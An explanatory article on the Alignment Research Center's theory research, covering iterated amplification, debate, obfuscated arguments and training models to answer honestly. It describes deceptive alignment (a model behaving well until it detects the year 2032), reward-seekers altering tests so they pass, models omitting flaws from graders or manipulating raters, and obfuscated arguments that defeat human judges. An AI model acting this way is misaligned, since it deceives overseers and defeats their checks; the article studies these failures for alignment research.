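# The Alignment Research Center's theory research: from iterated amplification to latent knowledge to heuristic explanations

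## The organisation, the problem and the basic terms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit organisation that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their builders and users intend. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in 2021. It has stayed small, and its website lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations.

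Most alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. ARC works largely with mathematics and small networks, and looks for methods that would still work on systems far more capable than today's. Its central idea has changed several times since 2021. ARC now wants to calculate how a neural network behaves on average by analysing its inner workings, and to get a better answer than running the network on random inputs would give. This calculation is relevant to AI risk because of the way networks learn.

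### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers, which may stand for the pixels of an image or the words of a question, and turns it into another list, which may stand for a label or the next word of an answer.

The simplest deep network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 1, and its weights are 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2 and the neuron passes on 0. If the second weight were 1, the sum would be 2 and the neuron would pass on 2. Without the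 non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC's main recent paper, write the whole network as

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi_L\!\left(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi_1\!\left(W^{(1)}x\right)\cdots\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input, each $W$ is a table of weights, each $\phi$ is the non-linear function of one layer, $L$ is the number of layers between input and output, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A typical network in their experiments has four such layers, each 256 neurons wide, for a total of 327,680 weights. Large language models have a more complex layout and many more weights, but they also alternate weighted sums with non-linear steps.

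A training program sets the network's weights. It starts with random values, runs the network on some examples and scores the outputs with a number called the loss, where lower is better. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly that way. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, millions of times. Ideally it would reduce the average loss over every input the network could meet, but it cannot compute that average, so at each step it uses the average over a few examples it draws. Training therefore corrects only behaviour that shows up on the examples drawn.

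Language models usually then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader gives it a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts people's ratings, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped pioneer at OpenAI, relies on people's judgements.

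### How good scores can mislead

A grader can reward a model only for what the grader can detect. If a model writes a long program and a reviewer has an hour to assess it, a flaw that the reviewer cannot find in that time will not lower the model's score. If the model knows something about the flaw that the reviewer does not, a confident description that omits it may score better than a candid one, and training will then reinforce such omissions. The gap between what the model knows and what the reviewer can detect widens as models become more capable than the people or weaker models that check their work.

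ARC calls its goal intent alignment. Hilton (2024), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, defines the problem as how to design AI systems "that are trying to do what their operators want". The definition concerns aims rather than competence. A model that tries to fix a user's program but fails through ignorance is still intent aligned, while one that hides the fault is not.

A model that behaves well throughout training may stop doing so in use, because the inputs it meets may come from a different distribution than its training examples. A distribution is a range of possible inputs together with how often each occurs, and a change from one distribution to another is called distribution shift. A familiar and mostly harmless example is an image classifier that was trained on daylight photographs and makes mistakes at night. ARC is worried about mistakes in which the model remains as capable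 as ever under the new conditions but stops trying to do what its operators want.

Deceptive alignment, also known as scheming, is the standard example. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes a system that reasons about its training objective and stops being intent aligned when it detects clues that it has left its training environment. The term goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which treats training as a search that may turn up a network with an objective of its own. Such a network is deceptively aligned if its objective differs from the training objective, but it has enough information about the training objective to seem to fit it better than it does. Jacob Hilton, who led ARC until 2026, gave the simpler example in *Low probability estimation* of a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

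Gradient descent has no obvious way to remove such a model. The model's outputs match those of an honest model on every training example, so its loss is the same, and changing its weights to make it more honest would not lower that loss. More training of the same kind might only make the model better at deceiving.

A model can also go wrong without any long-term plan. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimises for what it believes the grader rewards. If told to repair a program, such a model might alter the tests so that they pass. Penalties for altering tests would discourage this only where the grader can catch it.

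Reward-seeking is hard to tell apart from intent alignment, because graders mostly reward what users want. The 2026 study gives an example from programming. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and the model switches to that way. The model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user shares the preference. To separate these explanations, the study trains the model on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another, then checks whom the model follows. According to the study, the same approach could measure many other dispositions that are normally hard to measure because models can tell when someone is testing them.

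People disagree about how much these problems will grow. The Alignment Research Center expects current machine learning techniques to lead to severe misalignment if developers scale them up to large enough computers and datasets. It accepts that practitioners may adapt before the failures have catastrophic consequences, and argues only that having scalable methods ready further in advance would reduce the risk.

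### Random sampling and its error

The ordinary way to find out how often a model misbehaves is to test it. Draw $N$ inputs at random, run the model on each, and take the fraction of failures as an estimate of the true rate. This is random sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling, and it works for any quantity that has an average, the loss included. Its accuracy follows a simple rule:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{\text{variance}}{N}.$$

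The variance measures how much single results scatter around their true average. For an event that happens with probability $p$, it equals $p(1-p)$. Because the rule gives the squared error, running four times as many tests only halves the typical error.

Sampling has become the default method, and it works very well for common events. If a model fails half the time, the variance is 0.25, and 10,000 tests give a typical error of 0.005, or half a percentage point. The error doesn't depend on the number of weights, so 10,000 tests are as accurate for an enormous model as for a tiny one, though each test takes more compute.

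Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, the expected number of failures in 10,000 tests is 0.01, so about 99 times in 100 the tester sees none and estimates the rate at zero. In nearly all the remaining cases the tester sees exactly one and estimates the rate at one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The typical error is ten times the true rate. Estimating the rate to within about 10 per cent would take some 100 million tests, compared with 100 for an event as common as a coin landing heads. Yet a model that handles a billion requests would fail in this way about a thousand times, and even one failure is unacceptable if it is grave enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the method "extremely slow if catastrophes are rare", which is a particular problem in training, where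 the program needs a new estimate at every step.

More tests do not help with distribution shift, because the rule above holds only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs. A model that starts misbehaving only in 2032 will pass a billion tests on ordinary inputs from 2026. Testers can fake the date or search for inputs that set off bad behaviour, and such searches often find rare failures far faster than random tests do. But a search can also be infeasible. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* mentions that a model might implement something like a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that nobody knows how to run backwards. An input that triggers the failure could then exist without anyone being able to find it.

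In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues for distrusting tests of a model's behaviour. Anyone who relies on sampling assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. That is reasonable in most of science, because natural phenomena aren't optimised to mislead the people who measure them. But Winer thinks a model's weights are different, because gradient descent has heavily optimised them "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". He accepts sampling as a way to learn about the world's data, but wants to estimate the model's behaviour by analysing the model. In its later work, ARC tries to find out whether such an analysis is practical.

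### A short history of ARC

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the end of January 2021. On 27 April 2021, in *Announcing the alignment research center*, he introduced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as "a new non-profit focused on intent alignment research". He was then its only researcher. When *ARC is hiring!* appeared in early 2022, the research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC aimed to develop strategies that would work however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked internally.

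For a time ARC also housed a second, better-known team, ARC Evals, which tested what advanced models could do on their own. The team, now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), says it announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC and announced its new name on 4 December 2023. It now evaluates leading models before their release and reviews AI companies' own risk reports. Older references to "ARC" testing a company's model usually mean this team, whose work is separate from the theory research described here.

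Christiano left ARC in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (16 April 2024) describes his job as designing and running tests of advanced models, chiefly for capabilities that bear on national security. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton took over as ARC's executive director. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling laws and interpreting neural networks, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

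Christiano returned as executive director in the summer of 2026, having concluded that ARC's approach was the most promising fallback if more conventional methods fail. Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano remains a technical adviser to the government centre. He has accepted a seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices. In his government role, he is to recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

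The research itself falls roughly into these phases, of which the earliest predates ARC:

- 2015 to 2020: Christiano developed iterated amplification, a training scheme that uses many copies of a model to answer questions too hard for one, and then trains a new model to imitate the result.
- 2020 to 2021: He turned to the question of how to train a model to answer honestly, and to methods that would hold up in the worst case.
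- December 2021 to 2022: ARC published its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, on 14 December 2021, according to the forum index *Alignment Research Center*.
- From late 2022: The group began to look for heuristic arguments, a formal kind of explanation less strict than proof, and for ways to use them to notice when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.
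- 2024 to 2025: It worked on estimating the probability of outputs too rare to turn up in tests, and published experiments on small language models in October 2024.
- 2025: It reorganised its research around a single goal, to match or beat random sampling by analysing a network's structure.
- 2026: In May, Wu and colleagues reported that they had reached this goal for wide MLPs with random weights, which no training had yet shaped.

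## Iterated amplification, 2015 to 2020

From 2015, Christiano wanted to address the limits of human graders by building a stronger grader. A person would answer hard questions with help from many copies of the model in training. The model would then learn to match the person's assisted answers, and the process would repeat with the improved model.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) aimed iterated amplification at tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither do these tasks well nor judge anyone else's attempt. Waiting for results is too slow, since the effects of something like a new transit system may take ten years to show. Developers therefore tend to use a measurable substitute such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimises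 hard for good ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

Training a model to copy human behaviour closely carries less risk, but the resulting model can do little that people can't. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, presents it as a way to avoid this trade-off. Each training step stays close to imitation, and the gains in ability come from how a person combines copies of the model.

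### Amplification and distillation

In the amplification step, a person $H$ splits a question into subquestions. A separate copy of the current model $A$ answers each one, and the person uses these answers to answer the original question. The person and the copies together form a system, written $\text{Amplify}^H(A)$, which is slower than the model alone but should give better answers.

In the distillation step, a training program collects many questions together with the composite system's answers, and trains a new model to give those answers directly. The new model then takes the old one's place as the person's assistant:

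$$A_{t+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(A_t)\big).$$

Cotra compares the cycle to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network suggests moves, a search procedure runs the network many times to look further ahead, and training then adjusts the network to predict the move the search selected. The rules of Go determine who has won, but in iterated amplification a good answer is defined only by how the person splits questions and weighs the replies. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn the person's values this way while it was still acquiring its skills.

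One of their examples is the question of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. Suppose a model $A_0$ can already answer narrow questions about as well as a person could in a few minutes.

In the first round, the person works on mid-sized questions, such as which design would serve passengers better. She asks one copy of $A_0$ to compare waiting times, another to compare capacity on the busiest routes, and another to estimate how often each design would break down. The first design has shorter waits but more breakdowns, and she favours the second because she decides that reliability matters more. She handles questions about cost and risk in the same way. After many such questions, distillation produces $A_1$, which can compare two designs for usefulness, cost or risk in a single step.

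In the second round, she takes the original question. She learns from one copy of $A_1$ that the second design is more useful, from another that it costs more, and from a third that neither design carries unusual risks. She judges that the extra usefulness is worth the money and picks the second design. Distillation then produces $A_2$, which can answer the whole question directly.

If the person always asks three subquestions, $A_1$ imitates the work of four people and $A_2$ that of 13 (one at the top, three below her and nine below them). After ten rounds, the model imitates the work of 88,573 people. Nobody has to run a team of that size, because each round adds only one level of decomposition and the previous model stands in for everything below it. The final model doesn't have to reason as a tree, and may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

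In January 2016, Christiano gave the idealised limit of this process the name HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". It is a machine that answers every question exactly as a particular person would if that person could consult the machine:

$$\text{HCH}(Q) = H\text{'s answer to } Q \text{, given access to HCH}.$$

The definition is recursive and describes an endless tree in which a person consults copies of herself, who consult further copies. Nobody could build such a tree, but Christiano thought it was the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had many problems. Any real version has to replace perfect imitation with a trained model, and cannot be more capable than that model. He guessed that a version based only on predicting people would fall short of the model's full abilities, and that one trained to maximise an assisted person's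 ratings would probably reach them.

### What has to hold

The case for safety is an argument by induction. If the current model is aligned, and the person combines its copies without introducing anything harmful, then the combined system is aligned. If distillation copies that system faithfully, the next model is aligned too, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. A single bad step would therefore affect every later model.

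Distillation is a weak point because training checks only the answers, so it cannot rule out deceptive alignment. In her summary, Cotra simply requires the distillation method to introduce no misaligned optimisation and lose nothing important that the person values.

The scheme also needs hard questions to break down into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues argue that this requirement is weaker than it looks, because the breakdown doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one copy alone, the model still has something better to imitate. Human organisations outperform individuals, even though they have office politics and some tasks can't be divided among their members. The copies have no office politics, and they can work on such tasks one after another.

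That argument supports one round of improvement, but the scheme requires a long series of them. According to Cotra, this can work only if some people are above a threshold of general ability at which, given enough time, memory and similarly able assistants, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Neither she nor Christiano had evidence that such a threshold exists.

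### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and his co-authors tested the training loop on five artificial tasks:

- Find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items has run up to 63 times.
- Work out the value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions, many of which depend on earlier ones.
- Add up a function's values over all the six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks.
- Find the shortest distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links.
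- Find the label attached to the group of connected points that contains a given point.

A short hand-written program took the part of the person. It knew how to split each kind of question and could look up basic facts, but it had no way to answer a large question efficiently by itself. In the shuffling task, with $\sigma(x)$ as the place to which one shuffle sends item $x$, it used the rules

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))\big).$$

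To find an item's position after 13 shuffles, the program queried the model for the item's position after six, queried it again for where an item starting there would be after six more, and looked up the last shuffle without the model.

The model began by answering at random. The program could work out two or three shuffles from look-ups alone, so the model first learned to copy those answers. With the model's help, the program could then handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and eventually 63. The model never received a correct answer from outside to a question too big for the program's look-ups. A second network learned to imitate the program's choices, so that it could generate most of the training data in the program's place. If a human expert took the program's role, this would save much of the expert's time.

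For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, depending on the task. These figures aren't directly comparable, because showing how to split a question is much simpler than solving the whole problem. But needing so few demonstrations would be valuable wherever people can split a question but can't supply the full solution.

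The experiment showed that the loop can be stable even though the model's own answers help determine the targets it is trained on. Errors passed upwards, because answering a question at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below, but accuracy fell only slightly at each level.

The tests could not show whether people can split up real problems, because a program did the splitting, on problems chosen to suit it. The authors acknowledge this. The tests also could not show whether distillation preserves good intent, because a routine for shuffling items has no intentions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, which announced the work on 22 October 2018, described the idea as being in its very early stages and the tests as limited to "simple toy algorithmic domains".

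### Tests with people and books

Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, studied whether people can split up real problems. *Factored Cognition*, a 2018 talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, describes the set-up. Each participant sees one question in an isolated workspace, has perhaps 15 minutes, and can write notes, reply or pass subquestions to other participants. Information moves between workspaces only through questions and answers.

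In principle such a system can run any algorithm, so it fails on a problem only if people with 15 minutes each cannot collectively find the right one. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has built up concepts and intuitions over weeks. Newcomers would have to write all of that down explicitly, and he wasn't sure how they could.

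Ought (2020) then ran a test on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or false, then backed the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that weakened it. Other participants, who had not read the review, each judged a single step of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements.

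People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69 per cent. But the researchers had picked the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings gave 59 or 55 per cent. One-level arguments reached 65 per cent, too close to 69 to show that the second level helped.

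Some of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". He was describing immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation. The researchers examined nine false claims that judges had accepted, and in eight of them the judges had also failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

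Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on a larger scale at OpenAI, where Christiano was one of the project's two managers. Their GPT-3 model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, and the books averaged more than 100,000. A program cut each book into passages, the model summarised every passage, and then it summarised the summaries until only one summary was left. Human raters compared the model's attempts at each summary, seeing only the text the model had been given. If the raters had needed to read whole books, each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much.

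For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and scored the summaries out of seven. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a six and over 15 per cent got a five. Human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they scored far higher than the model's. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next.

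In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model, given only that passage, summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". Better summarising of the passage would not reliably fix this, because the missing information was elsewhere in the chapter. Wu and colleagues saw a deeper difficulty with details that matter only in combination, such as small signs of growing resentment that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

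The project used only part of Christiano's scheme. The team decided in advance how to split the book, and did not distil the whole procedure into a model that could summarise a book in one step. Current models can read a complete novel at once, so summarising one no longer requires the method.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, set out his doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), before most of these results appeared. It includes replies from Christiano, who accepted that the difficulties were real but disagreed about how hard they would be to overcome. He also thought that rival approaches would run into most of them.

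Yudkowsky's main complaint was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. The philosopher John Searle had imagined an English speaker in a room who produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules, without understanding a word. Yudkowsky adapted this into a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", in which thousands of good people each carry out a small step of a computation that none of them understands, so their goodness cannot influence the result.

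Yudkowsky asked how such a bureaucracy would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses information about how slopes change. Each worker knows arithmetic, can learn some algebra, and disappears after a day. He could not see how they would arrive at the technique unless they were blindly running a larger program that did the real thinking. Such a program might have its own aims, and might learn to manipulate the workers whose approval it sought.

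Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He hoped to start with weak agents that had no harmful optimisation inside them and combine them without adding any, so he wasn't relying on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He conceded that if the workers could make progress only by running an optimiser they didn't understand, the scheme would face the original problem again. He thought that whether they could do better depended on how far cognitive work can be broken up, which he proposed to settle by experiment.

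The Ought and OpenAI studies are the closest to that experiment, and they give Christiano limited support. People and models made some progress by working on fragments, but they lost the understanding that depends on seeing the whole. Neither study tried a task comparable to inventing a new optimisation method.

Yudkowsky also doubted that imitation would preserve alignment. He found the idea of exact imitation exciting, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have no hidden behavior that the person lacked. With ordinary training, a developer who rewards a program for solving Rubik's Cubes can test whether it solves them, but will find it much harder to confirm that it doesn't also send out a hidden radio signal. Yudkowsky argued that a copy that only looks human to human judges would have the same problem, since it could have any flaw that people can't detect. In iterated amplification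 the flaws could also compound, because each model imitates a system built from earlier imperfect imitations.

More exact copies would create a different problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that imitating a Go master well enough to fool scholars is harder than beating the master. An AI that could copy a thinking person in every respect that matters would already be very powerful, and someone would have to align it first.

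Here Christiano conceded that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped instead that a stronger overseer, built by amplification, would inspect the weaker model's internal reasoning and so recognise when an action had a harmful purpose. He called this informed oversight. Other techniques would have to prevent rare but disastrous failures. He said that if either informed oversight or preventing these failures proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. Such an overseer needs access to what the model knows, and ARC later made gaining that access its central problem.

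Yudkowsky also thought one version of the plan required a million separate predictors to check one another, which would make it a million times slower than its competitors. Christiano replied that that version had been only one possibility, that he had since become pessimistic about it, and that even a tenfold slowdown would probably be fatal. Yudkowsky did not believe the scheme would work, but he ended by recommending that donors give Christiano as much money as he could use.

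### Task decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Researchers on AI oversight still use task decomposition, but mostly to help people check a model's work, a more modest aim than Christiano's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split up questions it was unsure of and pass the least certain parts to people. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-finding, though each figure rests on 30 questions or fewer. Their accuracy at spotting deception did not rise, presumably because the model divided up the topic of a conversation and left out whether the speaker was being deceptive. In a larger study in October, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that a similar method raised the accuracy of groups of three raters from 62.5 to 64.5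 per cent overall, but lowered it from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters most. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) asks specialists to rule out answers within their own fields instead of splitting the task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) see two obstacles to using iterated amplification and related methods to judge whether a new AI system is safe. Some subquestions will still need judgements on which experts disagree, and no existing method can properly combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

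## The turn to honesty and worst-case theory, 2020 to 2021

Yudkowsky had asked whether people could split hard thinking into small steps. By 2020 Christiano was more worried about knowledge that a model acquires without any such steps, which amplification might never reveal.

### Inaccessible information

A model that predicts what Alice will say next may form a detailed picture of her thoughts, because her thoughts explain her words. Developers can check its predictions by listening to Alice but can't check claims about what she is thinking, so training the model on checked predictions doesn't train it to report her thoughts. Christiano called such facts inaccessible information. His other examples include whether someone has hacked a computer whose owner sees only the screen, and how much money a person really has when they see only a bank statement.

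Christiano called a fact accessible if people can check it with the help of other accessible facts, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would output it anyway. A model that learns to predict tomorrow might predict next month correctly with no further training, though he wasn't sure of this. He thought a model was unlikely to describe Alice's thoughts without being trained to, since it would need extra machinery to put its picture of her mind into words.

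In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines a society that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. The society trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and gets highly accurate forecasts, but nobody learns the laws of motion from them.

Amplification doesn't help much with this. It can reach any conclusion that a team of assistants could reach by reasoning, but the network's knowledge comes from gradient descent, a search so large that Christiano saw no way to divide it among assistants. Often the only justification for what a network knows may be that similar intuitions predicted well in the past. A programmer may similarly sense that some code will be hard to maintain without being able to say why.

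Developers could refuse to act on anything they couldn't check, but Christiano expected those who did to lose out to less cautious rivals. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on an easily measured number. Its code would decay and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither. An AI system with a measurable long-term goal, by contrast, could pursue it using everything it knew. He concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough on its own, although he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy.

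### Obfuscated arguments

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a close relative of amplification. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges who won. The debaters follow one branch of the argument, rather than every subquestion, down to a claim simple enough for the judge to assess. The hope was that an honest debater could always steer towards the branch containing the mistake.

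Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested this with people as debaters and judges, using physics problems too hard for the judges. At first the dishonest debaters won by dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous words, and the team changed the rules to prevent this. But they found no rule that would stop one tactic, which they called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with an error that neither debater can locate. Both know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

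A small example from logic shows how to build one. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

Together they imply $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of them must be false: the first if $A$ is false, the second if $A$ is true. Neither debater knows which. She then defends each assertion in the same way. For $A$, she picks another even-odds statement $B$ and asserts

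$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

Once she has done the same for $A \Rightarrow F$, there are four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 claims. An opponent who challenges one at random will find the flaw about once in a million debates.

The debater keeps choosing relevant subclaims that are probably true if her answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if it is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest arguments that they partly wrote out had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree filled in, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on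 the simplest claims.

Amplification has the same weakness, as Barnes explained in a comment. A question can be split into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and a wrong answer reached this way may look just like a right one unless someone unpacks the entire tree, which amplification is meant to make unnecessary.

The evidence came from a limited set of physics questions, and the team had not systematically checked whether fresh experts could find the errors. Still, it changed what the two researchers expected. They had hoped to verify any conclusion with an argument humans could understand, however long. Now they trusted only arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Many expert judgements rest on neither kind, because an expert can have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write out a case that a layperson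 could check.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that nobody has to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. The prover scores points when the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims are inconsistent with the earlier probability in the predicted direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

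Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 per cent probability of being true. The prover must then show that one of these estimates is wrong. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth and she gains little by challenging it. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth.

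An honest prover can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon,$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a critic has to discredit a quarter of those studies to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, $\rho$ is 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can make it certain that one of them is wrong.

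Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim can get an expected score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. If a prover answers correctly with probability $p$, some estimator can limit her expected score to about $p/\rho^{d+1}$, even if her arguments are unstable. A prover therefore can't expect to gain by lying. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if she makes few subclaims at a time.

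The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find one. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters have similar knowledge and abilities. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the six authors found and fixed.

The new rules take away the dishonest debater's advantage, but an honest debater whose only argument is long and fragile still loses. Barnes made this objection in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the work. She had always thought the problem was telling such honest arguments from dishonest ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She added that even a protocol that could tell them apart might miss inaccessible information,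 because there may be no human-understandable argument for some of what a model knows.

### Training a model to answer honestly

In 2021 Christiano took up a simpler plan that he had previously avoided. Developers would train a model to do a task and also to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. They would then hope that it answered the other questions honestly too. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) gives the example of a model that buys a stock because it expects a merger, and should mention the merger when asked. Many of the optimistic machine learning researchers he had met expected a plan like this to work once models were smart enough.

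But two kinds of model would do well in this training. One, which ARC later named the direct translator, works out what is true and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would answer and says that. If Alice's blackmailer has covered his tracks, only the direct translator will report the blackmail.

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano gives two reasons to expect training to produce the human simulator. People make mistakes when they write the training answers, and a model that predicts those mistakes fits the data better than one that answers truthfully. The human simulator may also be simpler, since a model that understands the world already understands people and can reuse that knowledge, whereas a direct translator needs extra rules to connect its own concepts to human language.

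He illustrated the gap by counting the bits needed to specify each model, assuming that training favours shorter specifications. If the model's knowledge of the world takes $N$ bits, perhaps a trillion, the human simulator might take $N + 1{,}000$ bits and the direct translator $N + 10{,}000$.

His proposal was to make the translation rules pay for themselves. The network would contain both ways of answering. Specifying these and half of its knowledge of the world takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. The training process then fills in the other half, which includes how people answer questions, and keeps only versions in which the two ways of answering agree on the training questions. If just one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible pictures of human behaviour would pass, the requirement saves 10,000 bits:

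$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000.$$

The honest model now takes no more bits to specify than the human simulator. To favour the honest model, Christiano would add questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but a more careful process, with AI assistance, gets right. A model that simulates ordinary labellers would no longer fit the data, and one that simulates the careful process might take $N + 2{,}000$ bits. He called the assumptions behind this comparison "somewhat-heroic".

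He soon described a case that the proposal didn't seem to handle. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), the model thinks in concepts that people lack, and has to convert its picture of the world into theirs before it can answer. It could learn the right conversion, or it could take a shortcut by working out what a camera would show and then what a person would conclude from the footage:

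$$c^*(s') = P\big(s \mid O(s) = O'(s')\big).$$

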